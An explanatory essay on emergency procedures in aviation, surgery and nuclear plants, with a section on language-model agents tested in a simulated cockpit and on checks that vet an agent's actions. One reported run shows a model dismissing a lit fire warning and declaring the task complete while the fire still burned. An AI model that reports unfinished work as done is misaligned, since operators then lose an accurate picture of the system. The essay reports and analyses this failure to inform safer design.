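Much of what pilots and clinicians rehearse in simulators is a written procedure. It helps them in an emergency only if they recognise the problem, find the right steps and have time to carry them out.

### From warning to checklist

The NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010) describes how US Airways pilots had to respond to a fault. One pilot kept control of the aircraft while the other identified the fault, silenced the warning and checked whether the fault called for memory items. These are emergency actions that a pilot must do immediately from memory, before opening any checklist. After any memory items were done, the captain decided who would fly, and the other pilot worked through the checklist.

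On many airliners, sensors detect a fault and a screen displays the steps for handling it. Sensors cannot detect everything, so crews also have a handbook of checklists. *Factors Affecting the Use of Emergency and Abnormal Checklists* (Burian, 2014) compared 11 of these handbooks from North American airlines. Each contained 162 to 383 checklists, of which 35 to 76 covered conditions with no automatic alert. To use a checklist that has no alert, a pilot has to recognise the condition and remember that the checklist exists. A short description of the condition often follows the title, so the pilot can confirm it is the right checklist.

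Usually one crew member reads each item aloud and another confirms it, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The crew may carry out each action as they hear it, or use the list to check what they have already done. Memorised actions also appear on the checklist, so the crew can check them afterwards.

Some checklist steps depend on a condition. After both engines fail, for example, the crew may have to check whether any fuel remains, and they try to restart the engines only if it does. Other steps have to wait until later in the flight. A hydraulic fault at cruising altitude may affect the flaps and brakes, and a crew busy with the approach can easily forget this.

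### What to memorise

Pilots memorise a step if they could lose control of the aircraft, consciousness or a vital system while looking it up. On the Boeing 737s in Au's *Line Pilot Performance of Memory Items* (2005), pilots had four such steps for a rapid loss of cabin pressure: put on oxygen masks, make sure they could talk to each other, switch the pressure control to manual and close the valve that lets air out of the cabin. The masks come first because a pilot at cruising altitude may have less than a minute of clear thought without oxygen.

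Almost everything else belongs on paper or a screen. *The Challenge of Aviation Emergency and Abnormal Situations* (Burian, Barshi and Dismukes, 2005) explains that stress harms well-practised movements much less than it harms working memory. A pilot under stress can therefore still handle the controls, but may struggle to work out the landing distance on a wet runway. *Checklist Memory Items* (Maltby, 2013), a trainee's study for the European aviation regulator, cites British guidance that a procedure for a crew of two or more should preferably have fewer than four memorised steps, and never more than six.

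Airlines differ widely in how much they ask pilots to memorise. In the handbooks that Burian compared, the total number of memory items ranged from 1 to 87. Some of this variation reflects differences between aircraft, but Burian and colleagues note that research has not settled which steps pilots must memorise.

Working from memory can even be slower. Au cites a study at United Airlines in which crews made an emergency descent either from memory or with a checklist. The crews using the checklist took longer to complete the steps but reached a safe altitude sooner. Some of the crews working from memory had forgotten to extend the speedbrakes, wing panels that help an aircraft descend quickly.

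Several airlines and manufacturers have reduced the number of steps that pilots must memorise. Electronic checklists make this easier, because the right one can appear when a sensor detects the fault. Some airlines also print the urgent steps on a separate card or the handbook's cover, so pilots can check them within seconds.

### Choosing the wrong checklist

A pilot can remember every step and still carry out the wrong procedure. Au asked 737 pilots at an airline's crew base to talk through five emergencies in front of a poster of the cockpit. They could use their handbook. They had not revised, because they thought the research was about the aircraft's warning system. Au excluded one pilot who guessed the study's purpose, which left 15.

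The pilots made 23 errors in choosing a checklist. Au attributed 20 of these to focusing on a single cue. The hardest emergency was an engine surge, the same fault that real crews had mistaken for a bomb. Only two of the 15 pilots found the right checklist, one of them after Au used the word "surging". Pilots most concerned by the banging noises chose the checklist for a fire or severe damage, while those most concerned by the engine's temperature chose one for overheating.

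Reading the steps sometimes showed pilots that they had opened the wrong checklist. When an engine showed no oil pressure during start-up, four pilots opened the checklist for low oil pressure, which led to one for shutting down an engine in flight. Two of them saw that steps such as preparing for a single-engine landing made no sense on the ground, and switched to the right checklist. Another kept reading and skipped the irrelevant steps until he reached the one that shut down the engine. Pilots don't have this safeguard while performing memory items, because they act before reading the checklist.

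Pilots also left out steps, as AI agents following written procedures sometimes do, and added others. They added most of these after a double engine failure, when several pilots said they would do whatever it took to restart an engine. Some were willing to let the engines overheat, which could turn a temporary loss of power into permanent damage.

Pilots had fewer problems with the procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which later mattered in the 737 MAX accidents. One pilot chose the wrong checklist and four added steps to the procedure, but Au's scenario had none of the conflicting alerts that the MAX crews faced.

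An extra step is not always a mistake. One of the four pilots who added steps to the stabiliser procedure had once stopped a real runaway by moving the electric trim switches, a step that was not in the checklist. Au's pilots also worked alone and without stress. A real crew would have more stress but also a second pilot who might notice an error. At a NASA symposium, a researcher who had watched crews train in simulators said the crews sometimes started on the wrong course of action but usually corrected themselves before going far.

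### Checklists in surgical crises

Surgeons long doubted that checklists could help in a crisis. Atul Gawande, senior author on the trial by Arriaga and colleagues, said in a release from its funder, the US health research agency AHRQ (2013), that many had considered such situations "too complex for simple checklists".

In the trial, 17 operating-room teams from three Boston-area hospitals worked through 106 simulated crises. The teams included anaesthesia staff, nurses, surgical technologists and a real or mock surgeon. Each team had checklists for a randomly chosen half of its crises and worked from memory in the rest. The crises included air bubbles in the bloodstream, a severe allergic reaction and an unexplained drop in blood pressure. The researchers counted how often teams missed life-saving steps, such as calling for help within a minute of an abnormal heart rhythm.

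Teams missed 6% of these steps with checklists and 23% without. After adjustment for learning, fatigue, and differences between teams, hospitals and scenarios, the risk of missing a step was 72% lower with a checklist (95% confidence interval 58% to 82%). Every team did better with the checklists, and 97% of participants said they would want one used if they were the patient.

In an earlier pilot, the checklists covered 12 crises and the researchers scored 46 steps, or about four per crisis. If errors are independent, a team will complete all four steps in 35% of crises at the higher error rate and in 78% at the lower one. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, since a team that misunderstands the problem may miss several steps at once.

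The large improvement is not surprising, because the researchers scored teams on steps that the checklists were meant to prompt. The simulations could not show whether patients would survive more often. The researchers had also made sure that checklists were available, whereas in a real emergency someone has to remember to get one out.

Some hospitals now keep crisis checklists in their operating rooms. Evidence about their use in real emergencies comes mainly from case reports and staff surveys. Clinicians describe emergencies in which reading the checklist aloud revealed a missed step, and others in which nobody opened it because events moved too fast or everyone was busy. Case reports probably favour successes, and neither kind of evidence can show whether the checklists affect survival.

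A trial would have to be very large to show whether checklists improve survival after cardiac arrest. If they raised survival from 75% to 80%, researchers would need about 2,200 arrests to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the rate in the Royal College of Anaesthetists' audit, it would take two and a half years for that many to occur across the whole United Kingdom.

### Three Mile Island and symptom-based procedures

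A surgical team can start treating a drop in blood pressure before it knows the cause. Before 1979, nuclear plant operators often had to identify the cause of an emergency before responding, because their emergency procedures were event-based, meaning each one dealt with a particular accident.

Suppose a tube breaks in a steam generator, where hot water from the reactor boils a separate supply of water. Radioactive water leaks into the steam. Under an event-based procedure, the operators must first diagnose the broken tube. They then find the damaged steam generator, isolate it and lower the reactor's pressure to slow the leak. This is efficient if the diagnosis is right, but the same steps may do harm in a different accident.

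On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania opened to reduce the reactor's pressure and stuck open. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. An indicator light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, but the light responded to the electrical signal sent to the valve, not to the valve's position.

According to the plant's procedure, the signs of a loss of coolant included falling pressure and a falling water level in the pressuriser, the tank that regulates the pressure. The operators saw the pressure fall but the level rise. The level rose because the leak was at the top of the tank and steam forming elsewhere in the system was pushing water into it. The operators concluded that the system had too much water and cut back the emergency pumps refilling it, and about half of the reactor core melted.

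After the accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission required plants to rewrite their emergency procedures so that operators could respond to symptoms without first identifying the cause. One such symptom is the loss of the subcooling margin, which is how far the cooling water is below its boiling point:

M = T_boil(p) − T

Here T is the water's temperature and T_boil(p) is its boiling point at pressure p. At 150 times atmospheric pressure, water boils at about 342°C, so water at 290°C has a margin of 52 degrees. If a leak reduces the pressure to 70 times atmospheric, the boiling point falls to about 286°C and the margin is gone, even though the water is no hotter.

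Under a symptom-based procedure, operators who lose this margin run the emergency pumps at full flow until it returns. They do not need to know whether a valve has stuck or a pipe has broken. If the operators at Three Mile Island had followed such a rule, they would have kept the pumps running despite the confusing water level.

This approach can cover accidents that nobody listed in advance. Twenty possible faults in a plant can combine into 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, too many to write a procedure for each. But to prevent a serious release of radiation, operators have to protect only about half a dozen functions, such as stopping the nuclear chain reaction, cooling the core and keeping the containment building sealed. A new combination of faults will usually show up as a threat to one of these.

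Symptom-based procedures still depend on working instruments. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, flooding cut the power to many of them, and operators could not read some of the values they needed. Treating symptoms can also be less efficient than repairing a known fault. Many plants therefore combine the two approaches. Operators follow the procedure for the accident they have diagnosed while a colleague regularly checks the safety functions, and they switch procedures if a safety function is threatened.

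### US Airways Flight 1549

Emergency procedures in aviation generally deal with particular aircraft systems rather than the whole situation, according to *Emergency and Abnormal Situations* (Burian, Barshi and Dismukes, 2003). They work best when one system fails in a familiar way. A 2005 paper by Burian and colleagues describes 107 reports of emergencies and other abnormal events. Crews and others handled 19 of 22 "textbook" events well, but only 6 of the other 85. Pilots file such reports voluntarily, usually when something has gone badly, so the true success rates are probably higher.

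US Airways Flight 1549, an Airbus A320, took off from LaGuardia Airport in New York on 15 January 2009 with 155 people on board. At about 2,800 feet it hit a flock of Canada geese, and both engines lost almost all their thrust. Three and a half minutes later, the crew landed the plane on the Hudson River. Everyone survived.

The first officer had just finished his A320 training, so he knew that a double engine failure was one of six emergencies for which pilots had to use the handbook instead of the screen. He already had the checklist out when the captain called for it 17 seconds after the bird strike.

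The three-page checklist had three parts. Part 1 covered restarting the engines, Part 2 covered what to do after a successful or failed restart, and Part 3 covered a forced landing or ditching. The crew reached the ninth of the 15 steps in Part 1.

| Steps in Part 1 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Turn on the ignition and set the thrust levers to idle | The crew did both, the ignition from memory |
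| Fly at 300 knots, the best speed for a restart | The aircraft was too low to reach this speed |
| Decide where to land | The captain chose the river |
| Turn on emergency electrical power if needed | The crew found that it was not needed |
| Notify air traffic control and reset a flight computer | The crew did both |
| After 30 seconds without a restart, switch the engines off, wait 30 seconds and switch them on | The first officer tried the engines one at a time, without success |
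| Below 25,000 feet, start the auxiliary power unit; below 20,000 feet, use its air for another restart | The crew did not get this far, but the captain had already started the unit |

Airbus designed the checklist for a failure above 20,000 feet. The waiting periods in Part 1 alone add up to 90 seconds, which is a small delay at cruising altitude but nearly half the time the crew of Flight 1549 had. Under Part 3, the crew should have prepared the aircraft for ditching before it descended through 3,000 feet, but it never climbed much above that height.

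Airbus had reasoned that both engines were most likely to fail at high altitude, because its aircraft spend most of their time there. But the likelihood also depends on the failure rate at each altitude, and birds are a much greater danger near the ground, where crews also have the least time to respond.

An earlier attempt to improve the checklist had made it longer. Crews in previous accidents had said it was hard to jump between procedures, so in 2005 Airbus added the ditching steps to the checklist for a double engine failure. It left out the step of switching off the ground-proximity alarms, which was in the separate ditching checklist. On Flight 1549, those alarms suppressed the low-speed warning. The omission made no difference that day because the crew never reached the ditching steps.

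The first officer spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to restart engines that were beyond repair. He could not have known this, and if the engines had merely flamed out, a restart might have saved the aircraft. The NTSB recommended developing technology to show pilots whether a damaged engine can still recover. It also recommended a checklist for double engine failure at low altitude, which it concluded the crew would have been more likely to complete.

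The captain's most useful departure from the checklist was starting the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail, immediately after the bird strike. This kept the electrical supply and the flight computers' stall protection working. If he had followed the checklist in order, he would not have reached that step.

The NTSB also recommended that checklist designers consider "gates", points where a crew stops and checks whether the procedure still fits. A gate might direct pilots below 3,000 feet straight to the landing steps. A gate could also have helped the crew of Swissair Flight 111, which caught fire in 1998. Their checklist would have taken 20 to 30 minutes, but the aircraft crashed about 20 minutes after they detected the problem.

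The FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214*, a review of the Flight 1549 accident on the Hudson, reports that the agency now expects restart procedures for new airliners, and for those with major design changes, to cover the failure of both engines at low altitude. That fills the gap the accident exposed, but the handbook still won't cover some other emergencies.

Crews need judgement even when they have extra time. In 2010, an engine on Qantas Flight 32, an Airbus A380, broke apart in flight. Haslbeck, Gontar and Schubert, in *How Can Procedures and Checklists Help Pilots in Abnormal Flight Situations?*, note that the crew had plenty of fuel and other pilots on board to help, yet chose not to complete every procedure. They had to understand what was still working to decide which steps they could safely leave out.

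## AI agents carrying out emergency procedures

A pilot who knows an emergency checklist may still skip a step or open the wrong list, and a language model can fail in the same ways. Most tests of language models in aviation would not reveal this, because they consist of written questions and don't require the model to carry out a procedure. *Pre-Flight* (Brooker and Hughes, 2026), for example, tests knowledge of aviation operations.

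Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AeroCopilotBench*, built a simulated cockpit in which LLM agents have to carry out the procedures themselves.

### The simulated cockpit

The tasks come from the handbooks of two light aircraft. The Cessna 172S has one engine and fixed landing gear. The Piper PA-44-180 has two engines, retractable gear, and propellers that a pilot can feather, which means turning the blades edge-on to the air to reduce drag after an engine fails. The researchers created 73 tasks by taking 12 kinds of emergency from the handbooks and varying details such as which engine had failed.

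The model monitors the aircraft's systems while an imaginary captain flies. It can read instruments, move switches and levers, and look up information such as the weather. It cannot directly change whether an engine is running or a fire is burning. An electrical fire in the Cessna goes out only after the model has cut the power, closed the vents and used the extinguisher.

Each task has goals, which describe the state the aircraft should be in at the end, and safety constraints, which apply throughout. There are 259 constraints across the 73 tasks. One forbids opening the cabin vents while a fire is still burning, and another forbids feathering the propeller of a working engine. A run succeeds only if the model meets every goal and never breaks a constraint. Reversing a dangerous action does not cancel the violation, and the model gets no message when it breaks a constraint.

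The researchers supplied no handbook text, so the models had to work from memory. Pilots have an easier task, since Cessna's handbook prints in bold the steps they should memorise, and they can read the rest. But the models could think for a long time without penalty, because the simulated cockpit changes only when the model acts. The researchers did not test human pilots, so there is no human score for comparison.

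### Reliability over a whole procedure

Twelve models attempted each task three times, for a total of 2,628 runs. The table gives the results for six of the models. The last column is the cube of the first. It gives the share of tasks on which a model would succeed all three times if its chance of success were the same on every task.

| Model | Successful runs | Runs without a safety violation | Tasks with three successes | Three successes expected |
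|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 72.6% | 97.3% | 53.4% | 38% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59.4% | 99.5% | 42.5% | 21% |
| Qwen3.7-max | 58.9% | 90.4% | 50.7% | 20% |
| GLM-5.1 | 53.0% | 96.3% | 41.1% | 15% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 28.3% | 86.3% | 12.3% | 2% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 12.3% | 79.9% | 2.7% | 0.2% |

In two-thirds of the 1,604 failed runs, the model achieved the procedure's essential result but left something else undone.

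Small error rates compound over long procedures. If a model performs each step correctly with probability r, and errors are independent, it completes all n steps with probability r^n. A model that is 98% reliable at each step would complete a 20-step procedure about 67% of the time (0.98^20). Twenty steps is realistic, since the correct solution to one of the electrical-fire tasks involves more than 20 control settings. To complete 99% of such procedures, a model would need to be 99.95% reliable at each step, or make only one error in 2,000 steps.

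This formula assumes that every step is equally hard, which is inconsistent with the results of the repeated runs. GPT-5.6-sol, the best of the 12 models, succeeded in 72.6% of its runs. If it had that chance on every task, it would succeed three times in a row on about 38% of them. It did so on 53.4% (39 of 73), and all its failures were in the other 34 tasks, where it succeeded in 42 of 102 runs. It handled an engine failure during flight in the Piper correctly in 35 of 36 runs, but an engine fire in the same aircraft in only 1 of 12.

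An average score is therefore a poor guide to how a model will handle any particular emergency. But when failures are concentrated in certain emergencies, testing can find them. Qwen3.7-max succeeded about as often as Gemini 3.5 Flash overall, but its successes were more repeatable, so it would be easier to list the emergencies it can and cannot handle. Three runs are too few to make that list, because a model that fails one time in ten will still succeed three times in a row 73% of the time.

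### Forgotten steps and plausible mistakes

To find out why models failed, Yuan and colleagues read all 557 failed runs of four models that return their written reasoning. GPT-5.6-sol was not one of the four.

In 54% of these runs, the model was inconsistent for no visible reason. It left out a step that it had performed in another run of the same kind of emergency, or set a control correctly and later changed it to a wrong setting. GPT-5.6-sol had a similar problem. The researchers recorded 25 omitted steps in its failed runs, and it had performed 22 of them in at least one of its other two attempts at the same task. It evidently could perform most of these steps but did not do so reliably. Surgical teams in the simulated crises missed far fewer steps when they had a checklist in front of them. A checklist might help a model for the same reason, but the researchers did not test this.

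In 39% of the runs, the model gave a reason for doing something that conflicted with the handbook. (A run could show more than one kind of failure.) DeepSeek-V4-Pro did this during an electrical fire in the Cessna. The procedure begins with switching off the standby battery, but the model left it on, reasoning that it "should probably stay in ARM for normal operation". The fire could not go out while the battery was on. The model checked the warning panel five more times, and the fire warning was lit each time. It concluded that the light "might just stay lit until we reset things", opened the vents, turned the power back on and declared the task complete while the fire was still burning.

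Pilots make this kind of error too. In Landman's model of surprise, a person who sees evidence that contradicts their understanding of a situation may decide the evidence is wrong. A handbook would have given DeepSeek-V4-Pro the instruction to switch off the battery. It might not have corrected the second mistake, because to follow an instruction to open the vents once the fire is out, the model would still have had to recognise that the fire was burning.

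Several models made the same mistakes for the same reasons:

| Emergency | What the handbook requires | What models did | Reason they gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical fire, Cessna | Keep the vents closed until the fire is out | Opened them early | To clear the smoke |
| Alternator fault, Cessna | Switch off the first group of avionics | Left it on | It is needed for communication and navigation |
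| Engine fire, Piper | Open the cowl flap, which lets air out of the engine compartment | Closed it | To starve the fire of oxygen |
| Propeller turning too fast, Piper | Slow it down and keep the engine running | Shut the engine down | The speed control must have failed |

All four models made the first two mistakes, and three of the four made each of the others. The reasons behind these mistakes are sensible as general advice, which is probably why different models arrived at them. A second model would be a poor check on the first if both had learned the same advice.

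Greater general ability seems to help less with these mistakes. The researchers compared the 20 tasks from the four emergencies with 20 others that the weakest models found equally hard. Across the 12 models, a 10-point rise in the overall success rate went with a rise of about 4 points on the tasks from the four emergencies and 14 points on the comparison tasks. Part of that difference arises because the researchers picked emergencies in which at least one of the two stronger models they had analysed went wrong. But GPT-5.6-sol, which was not used in the selection, also did worse on these tasks, succeeding in 40% of runs compared with 80% on the comparison tasks.

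The researchers also gave six of the models a written test of 1,200 multiple-choice questions on aviation. The models scored between 74% and 89%, while their success rates in the cockpit ranged from 12% to 59%. This gap proves little, because a single cockpit run requires many correct decisions. Someone who got each step right 89% of the time would complete a 20-step procedure about 10% of the time. Comparing the models with each other is more informative. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B did about as well as DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the written test but succeeded in 19% of cockpit runs, compared with 46% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. GPT-5.6-sol did not take the written test, so it is unclear whether its lead in the cockpit came from knowing more or from working more carefully.

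### Supplying the manual

The obvious remedy for a model that misremembers a handbook is to supply the relevant passages when it needs them, a method engineers call retrieval-augmented generation. *LeRAAT* (Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2025) did this for an Airbus A320neo in a flight simulator. The software splits the aircraft's manuals into short, overlapping passages and represents each one as a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists. When a warning goes off or the pilot asks a question, the software finds the ten passages closest to the situation and sends them to GPT-4o with the flight data, the warnings, the weather and a list of nearby airports. GPT-4o then writes advice for the pilot.

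Three professional pilots tried the system in two emergencies. In one, the fuel in the two wings became unbalanced, and the assistant identified a possible leak and ranked the airports the pilot could divert to. In the other, two hydraulic pumps failed shortly before landing in bad weather, and the assistant advised the pilot to continue with the landing because more systems might fail during a longer flight. The pilots liked the advice on airports and wanted to talk to the assistant instead of typing. Those who followed its advice finished sooner, but three pilots are too few to draw a conclusion from. Schlichting and colleagues did not measure how often the advice was correct.

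The Stanford laboratory behind LeRAAT then tested an assistant in a real aircraft. Beach reports in *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots* that 24 pilots from the US Air Force Test Pilot School flew a Learjet 25 through two scenarios, once with the assistant and once without. The assistant ran on an iPad and searched the aircraft's documents. The team wanted to measure how it affected workload, decisions and the diagnosis of confusing failures. This comparison is a much better test than a demonstration if the team varied which flight came first, since pilots may improve with practice. The team was still analysing the results when Stanford described the trials, so the trials do not yet show whether the assistant helps.

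Access to manuals does not always help. Arnold, Robertson and colleagues, in *A Pilot Study*, recreated the conditions of two fatal accidents in a simulator with 23 pilots. Some of the pilots had a voice assistant, based on the 2024 model Claude 3 Opus, that could search the aircraft's manuals and other flying material. In the first scenario, the engine lost part of its power during take-off. The only sign was an engine speed of about 2,500 revolutions per minute instead of at least 2,650, and the right response was to stop. Every pilot with this assistant took off and crashed. In the second scenario, a take-off from a hot mountain airport, 36% of the pilots with this assistant got safely over the terrain. The researchers blame false statements by the model for two of the crashes.

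Newer models make fewer such errors, but a better model would not have solved the main problem in the first scenario, which was that the assistant only answered questions. A pilot who has not noticed a fault has no reason to ask about it. Pilots did far better with another system that gave short warnings unprompted. Every pilot had one of the two systems, so the experiment cannot show whether the voice assistant was better or worse than no assistant.

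Another approach is to prepare the model more as an airline prepares a pilot. *AviationCopilot* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system inspired by human pilot training. Yuan and colleagues classify its test, OpenAviation, as written questions without a working cockpit, so good results on it would not show whether the system can carry out a procedure from beginning to end.

### Checking an action before it takes effect

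Engineers can put a check between the model and the machine instead of making the model more reliable. *Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants* (Gill, Vyas and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on a simulated plant that mixes liquids from three tanks in a fourth. A pipe became clogged, and the model had to notice this from the sensor readings and increase the power of a pump. The system first tested each proposed action in a second simulation of the plant, known as a digital twin. If the result failed a rule-based check, the model received an explanation and tried again.

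GPT-4o got all 15 actions right, with one retry, when given a description of the plant in ordinary language. When given the plant's simulation code instead, it got 12 right with six retries. These figures come from one fault in one small unit, so they are weak evidence of how well the method would handle a fault that needed a different response. The experiment also lacked a safe fallback. In the design, a safety system takes over when the model runs out of retries, but the published pseudocode sends the model's latest action to the plant anyway.

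Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, set out a stricter version. The plant carries out a proposed action a only if

V(x, a, K, M) = accept

where V is the check, x is the state of the plant, K is stored knowledge about its equipment and M is a model of how it behaves. If the retries run out, control passes to a conventional safety system.

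The check can be symbolic or use a simulation. A symbolic check looks for violations of fixed rules, such as a command for a valve that does not exist or a change of operating mode that the plant does not allow. It is fast, but it would approve a target temperature that the cooling system cannot reach. A simulation would catch that but take longer. It can also misrepresent the plant, just as a flight simulator can misrepresent an aircraft. If a digital twin does not include a clogged pipe, the check may approve an action that works only when the pipe is clear. Vyas and colleagues provide two simulated plants for testing such checks but report no performance figures.

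A person can also act as the check. *NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes software for nuclear control rooms that estimates how likely the operator is to make an error and requires human approval when the risk is too high. The researchers tried it on a reactor shutdown procedure with three graduate students (a later passage in the paper mentions six participants). They compared its estimates of workload and timing with the students' experience, but did not report how often it stopped bad advice. One part of the risk calculation can take up to 150 seconds, which may be acceptable in a slow reactor transient but would have used up most of the time available to the crew of Flight 1549.

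In the cockpit results, 296 of the 1,604 failed runs included a safety violation. In the other 1,308, the model did nothing forbidden but stopped before it had finished, so a check that only blocked forbidden actions could not have helped. Those runs needed a check that prevented the model from ending the task until it had met every goal.

Engineers could write both checks for a procedure in a handbook, but they could then probably write ordinary software to perform the procedure too. Vyas and colleagues advise against using a language model where fixed rules already cover the problem. A model has more to offer when nobody planned for the fault, but that is also when engineers will find it hardest to specify in advance which actions are safe.

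## Understanding how a system works

A procedure covers only the faults its writers foresaw, or the symptoms they expected faults to produce. When nothing in the handbook fits, a pilot or operator has to work out a response from knowledge of how the machine works. It is not obvious how much of this knowledge to teach, because teaching it takes time and most people use telephones well without knowing how the network connects a call.

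### Learning what is inside a device

In *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, Kieras and Bovair (1983) taught 40 people to operate a small control panel with a switch, a selector knob, two buttons and four lights. The aim was to make one of the lights flash. Half the participants learned the procedures by rote. The other half first studied a diagram that presented the panel as the controls of a "phaser bank", a weapon from *Star Trek*. In the diagram, power flowed from the ship through a booster to two accumulators, the knob selected an accumulator, and a button released its energy to the weapon.

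Both groups then learned the same ten procedures, two for normal operation and eight for malfunctions. Some procedures included unnecessary steps so the researchers could see who would find a shorter way.

| Measure | Studied the diagram | Learned by rote |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to learn a procedure | 194 seconds | 270 seconds |
| Correct procedures, all tests | 80% | 67% |
| Correct procedures, one week later | 78% | 71% |
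| Possible shortcuts taken, one week later | 48% | 16% |

But the diagram took 1,141 seconds to learn and saved only about 760 seconds over the ten procedures. At that rate, people would have to learn about 15 procedures before it saved any training time.

Studying the diagram also made people more likely to give up without pressing the firing button, which accounted for 28% of their errors, compared with 5% in the rote group. They may have reasoned from the lights that the device could not work. When the weapon itself was broken, the diagram group could have inferred from a lit indicator that the main accumulator was fine and that there was no point in trying the other one. Most people in both groups tried it anyway. A week later, 11% of the diagram group handled this fault correctly, compared with 21% of the rote group.

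In a second experiment, ten people had to work out the procedures for themselves. On their first run through the malfunctions, those who knew the diagram tried an average of 9.2 actions per malfunction, and the others tried 23.1. By the final run, both groups needed about eight. The others could catch up through trial and error only because a wrong action on this panel did no harm.

*A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model* (Kieras, 1984) then tested which part of the explanation mattered. Of the 30 participants, those who learned which control governed which path of power needed 6.3 actions on average, whether or not the explanation mentioned *Star Trek*. Those who learned only the invented physics of the weapon, including antimatter and rings of stored energy, needed 17.7, and those given no explanation needed 24.3. The difference between the last two groups was not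 statistically significant, but with five people in each, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit.

Knowing how the parts were connected helped most. Similarly, for a pilot with a hydraulic failure, knowing which system moves which control surface probably matters more than knowing how a hydraulic pump works.

### Causes and symptoms in medicine

Medical schools face a similar choice between teaching a disease as a list of symptoms and teaching how it produces them. In *Exploring cognitive integration of basic science and its effect on diagnostic reasoning*, Lisk, Agur and Woods (2016) taught one group of novices the clinical features of several disorders together with their causes, and another group the features alone. A week later, the group that had learned the causes diagnosed more accurately and better understood which features were important. Because a cause can link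 several symptoms, a student who forgets one symptom may be able to work it out.

Asking students to produce the explanations themselves may work less well. In *Teaching clinical reasoning through hypothetico-deduction is (slightly) better than self-explanation*, 88 second-year medical students worked through cases in small groups. Some groups gave a diagnosis and explained how the disease caused the findings. Others received the symptoms one at a time and proposed possible diagnoses as they went. A week later, the students who had proposed diagnoses as they went did slightly better at diagnosing new heart cases, but they averaged only 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. Students who know this little may produce poor explanations. Proposing diagnoses was also closer to what the test required.

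Causal knowledge is most useful when a student has to predict something new. *Causal Mechanistic Reasoning as a Tool to Explore Medical Students' Predictions* describes 88 students' attempts to predict a side effect of SGLT2 inhibitors. These diabetes drugs make the kidneys pass sugar into the urine, where it can feed microbes and lead to infection. Two-thirds of the students predicted the infections, but only a quarter gave a complete causal explanation. Causal reasoning and correct predictions were strongly associated (Cramér's V was 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1). This does not establish that the reasoning produced the predictions, since students who knew more pharmacology would have done better at both.

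### Minimum control speed

A twin-engine aeroplane with one failed engine shows what a causal explanation can add to a rule. The working engine is off to one side, so its thrust turns the nose towards the failed side. The pilot keeps the aeroplane straight with the rudder, the hinged panel on the tail fin.

Let T be the difference in thrust between the two sides, including the drag of the failed engine, and let a be the distance from the engine to the aeroplane's centreline. The turning moment is then Ta. The rudder deflects air, and its sideways force grows with the square of the airspeed V:

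F = ½ρV²SC

Here ρ is the density of the air, S is the area of the fin and rudder, and C depends on how far the pilot has moved the rudder, up to a limit C_max. If the fin is a distance l behind the centre of gravity, its turning moment is Fl. At the lowest speed at which full rudder can hold the aeroplane straight, the two moments are equal:

Ta = ½ρV²SC_max l

Solving for V gives the minimum control speed:

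V_mc = √(2Ta / (ρSC_max l))

Take round numbers that would suit a small airliner: a thrust difference of 100,000 newtons, an engine 5 metres from the centreline, a fin of 25 square metres placed 15 metres behind the centre of gravity, a C_max of 0.8 and air at sea level. The minimum control speed is then 52 metres per second, or 101 knots. (Official figures also allow the pilot to bank up to five degrees towards the working engine, which lowers the speed somewhat.)

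At 80 knots, full rudder can balance only a little over 60% of the working engine's turning moment, so the nose swings towards the failed engine. The wing on the other side moves faster through the air and produces more lift, so the aeroplane also rolls towards the failed engine. A pilot whose aeroplane is sinking will naturally want more power, but adding it makes the roll worse, because the turning moment increases at once while the rudder becomes stronger only as the aeroplane gains speed.

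Reducing power has the opposite effect. V_mc is proportional to the square root of the thrust difference, T, so halving T multiplies V_mc by 1/√2, or about 0.71. This lowers V_mc from 101 knots to 72, and a pilot flying at 80 knots has control again. The aeroplane loses height, however, because it has less thrust to keep it up. The pilot can also gain speed by lowering the nose, but this loses height too.

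A pilot could memorise the rule to reduce power and lower the nose, but the explanation becomes more useful when something else changes. If damage halves the rudder's force, the minimum control speed rises by 41%, to 143 knots, and the handbook figure no longer applies. A pilot who knows where that figure comes from can see that they need to land faster or with less power, even without knowing the new number. Pilots in Landman's 2018 experiment faced a similar combination of problems.

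### United Airlines Flight 232

On 19 July 1989, the crew of United Airlines Flight 232 had to use uneven thrust to steer. Their DC-10 was flying from Denver to Chicago with 296 people on board when a large disc in the tail engine broke apart. Fragments cut the lines of all three hydraulic systems, and the fluid drained away. The aeroplane had no manual backup, so the pilots could no longer move the control surfaces.

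There was no procedure for this. According to the NTSB, the manufacturer, the FAA and the airline had all considered the loss of three independent systems too unlikely to need one. The flight engineer called United's maintenance experts by radio, but they had nothing to suggest.

The aeroplane still had an engine under each wing. Adding thrust on one side turned it towards the other. Because both engines were below the centre of gravity, adding thrust to both raised the nose. The hardest problem was a slow oscillation in which the aeroplane repeatedly dived, gained speed, climbed and slowed down. Captain Al Haynes later explained in a talk at NASA that the crew had to add power when the nose dropped, even though the speed was already rising, and reduce it when the nose came up. This felt wrong, but it was necessary because more thrust raised the nose and less thrust lowered it.

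Dennis Fitch, a DC-10 instructor travelling as a passenger, came to the cockpit and worked the two throttles while the others flew, talked to controllers and prepared to land. The crew reached the airport at Sioux City, Iowa, 44 minutes after the failure. They were flying much faster than normal because they could not extend the flaps. Just before touchdown the right wing dropped, and the aeroplane hit the ground, broke up and caught fire. The crash killed 112 people, and 184 survived.

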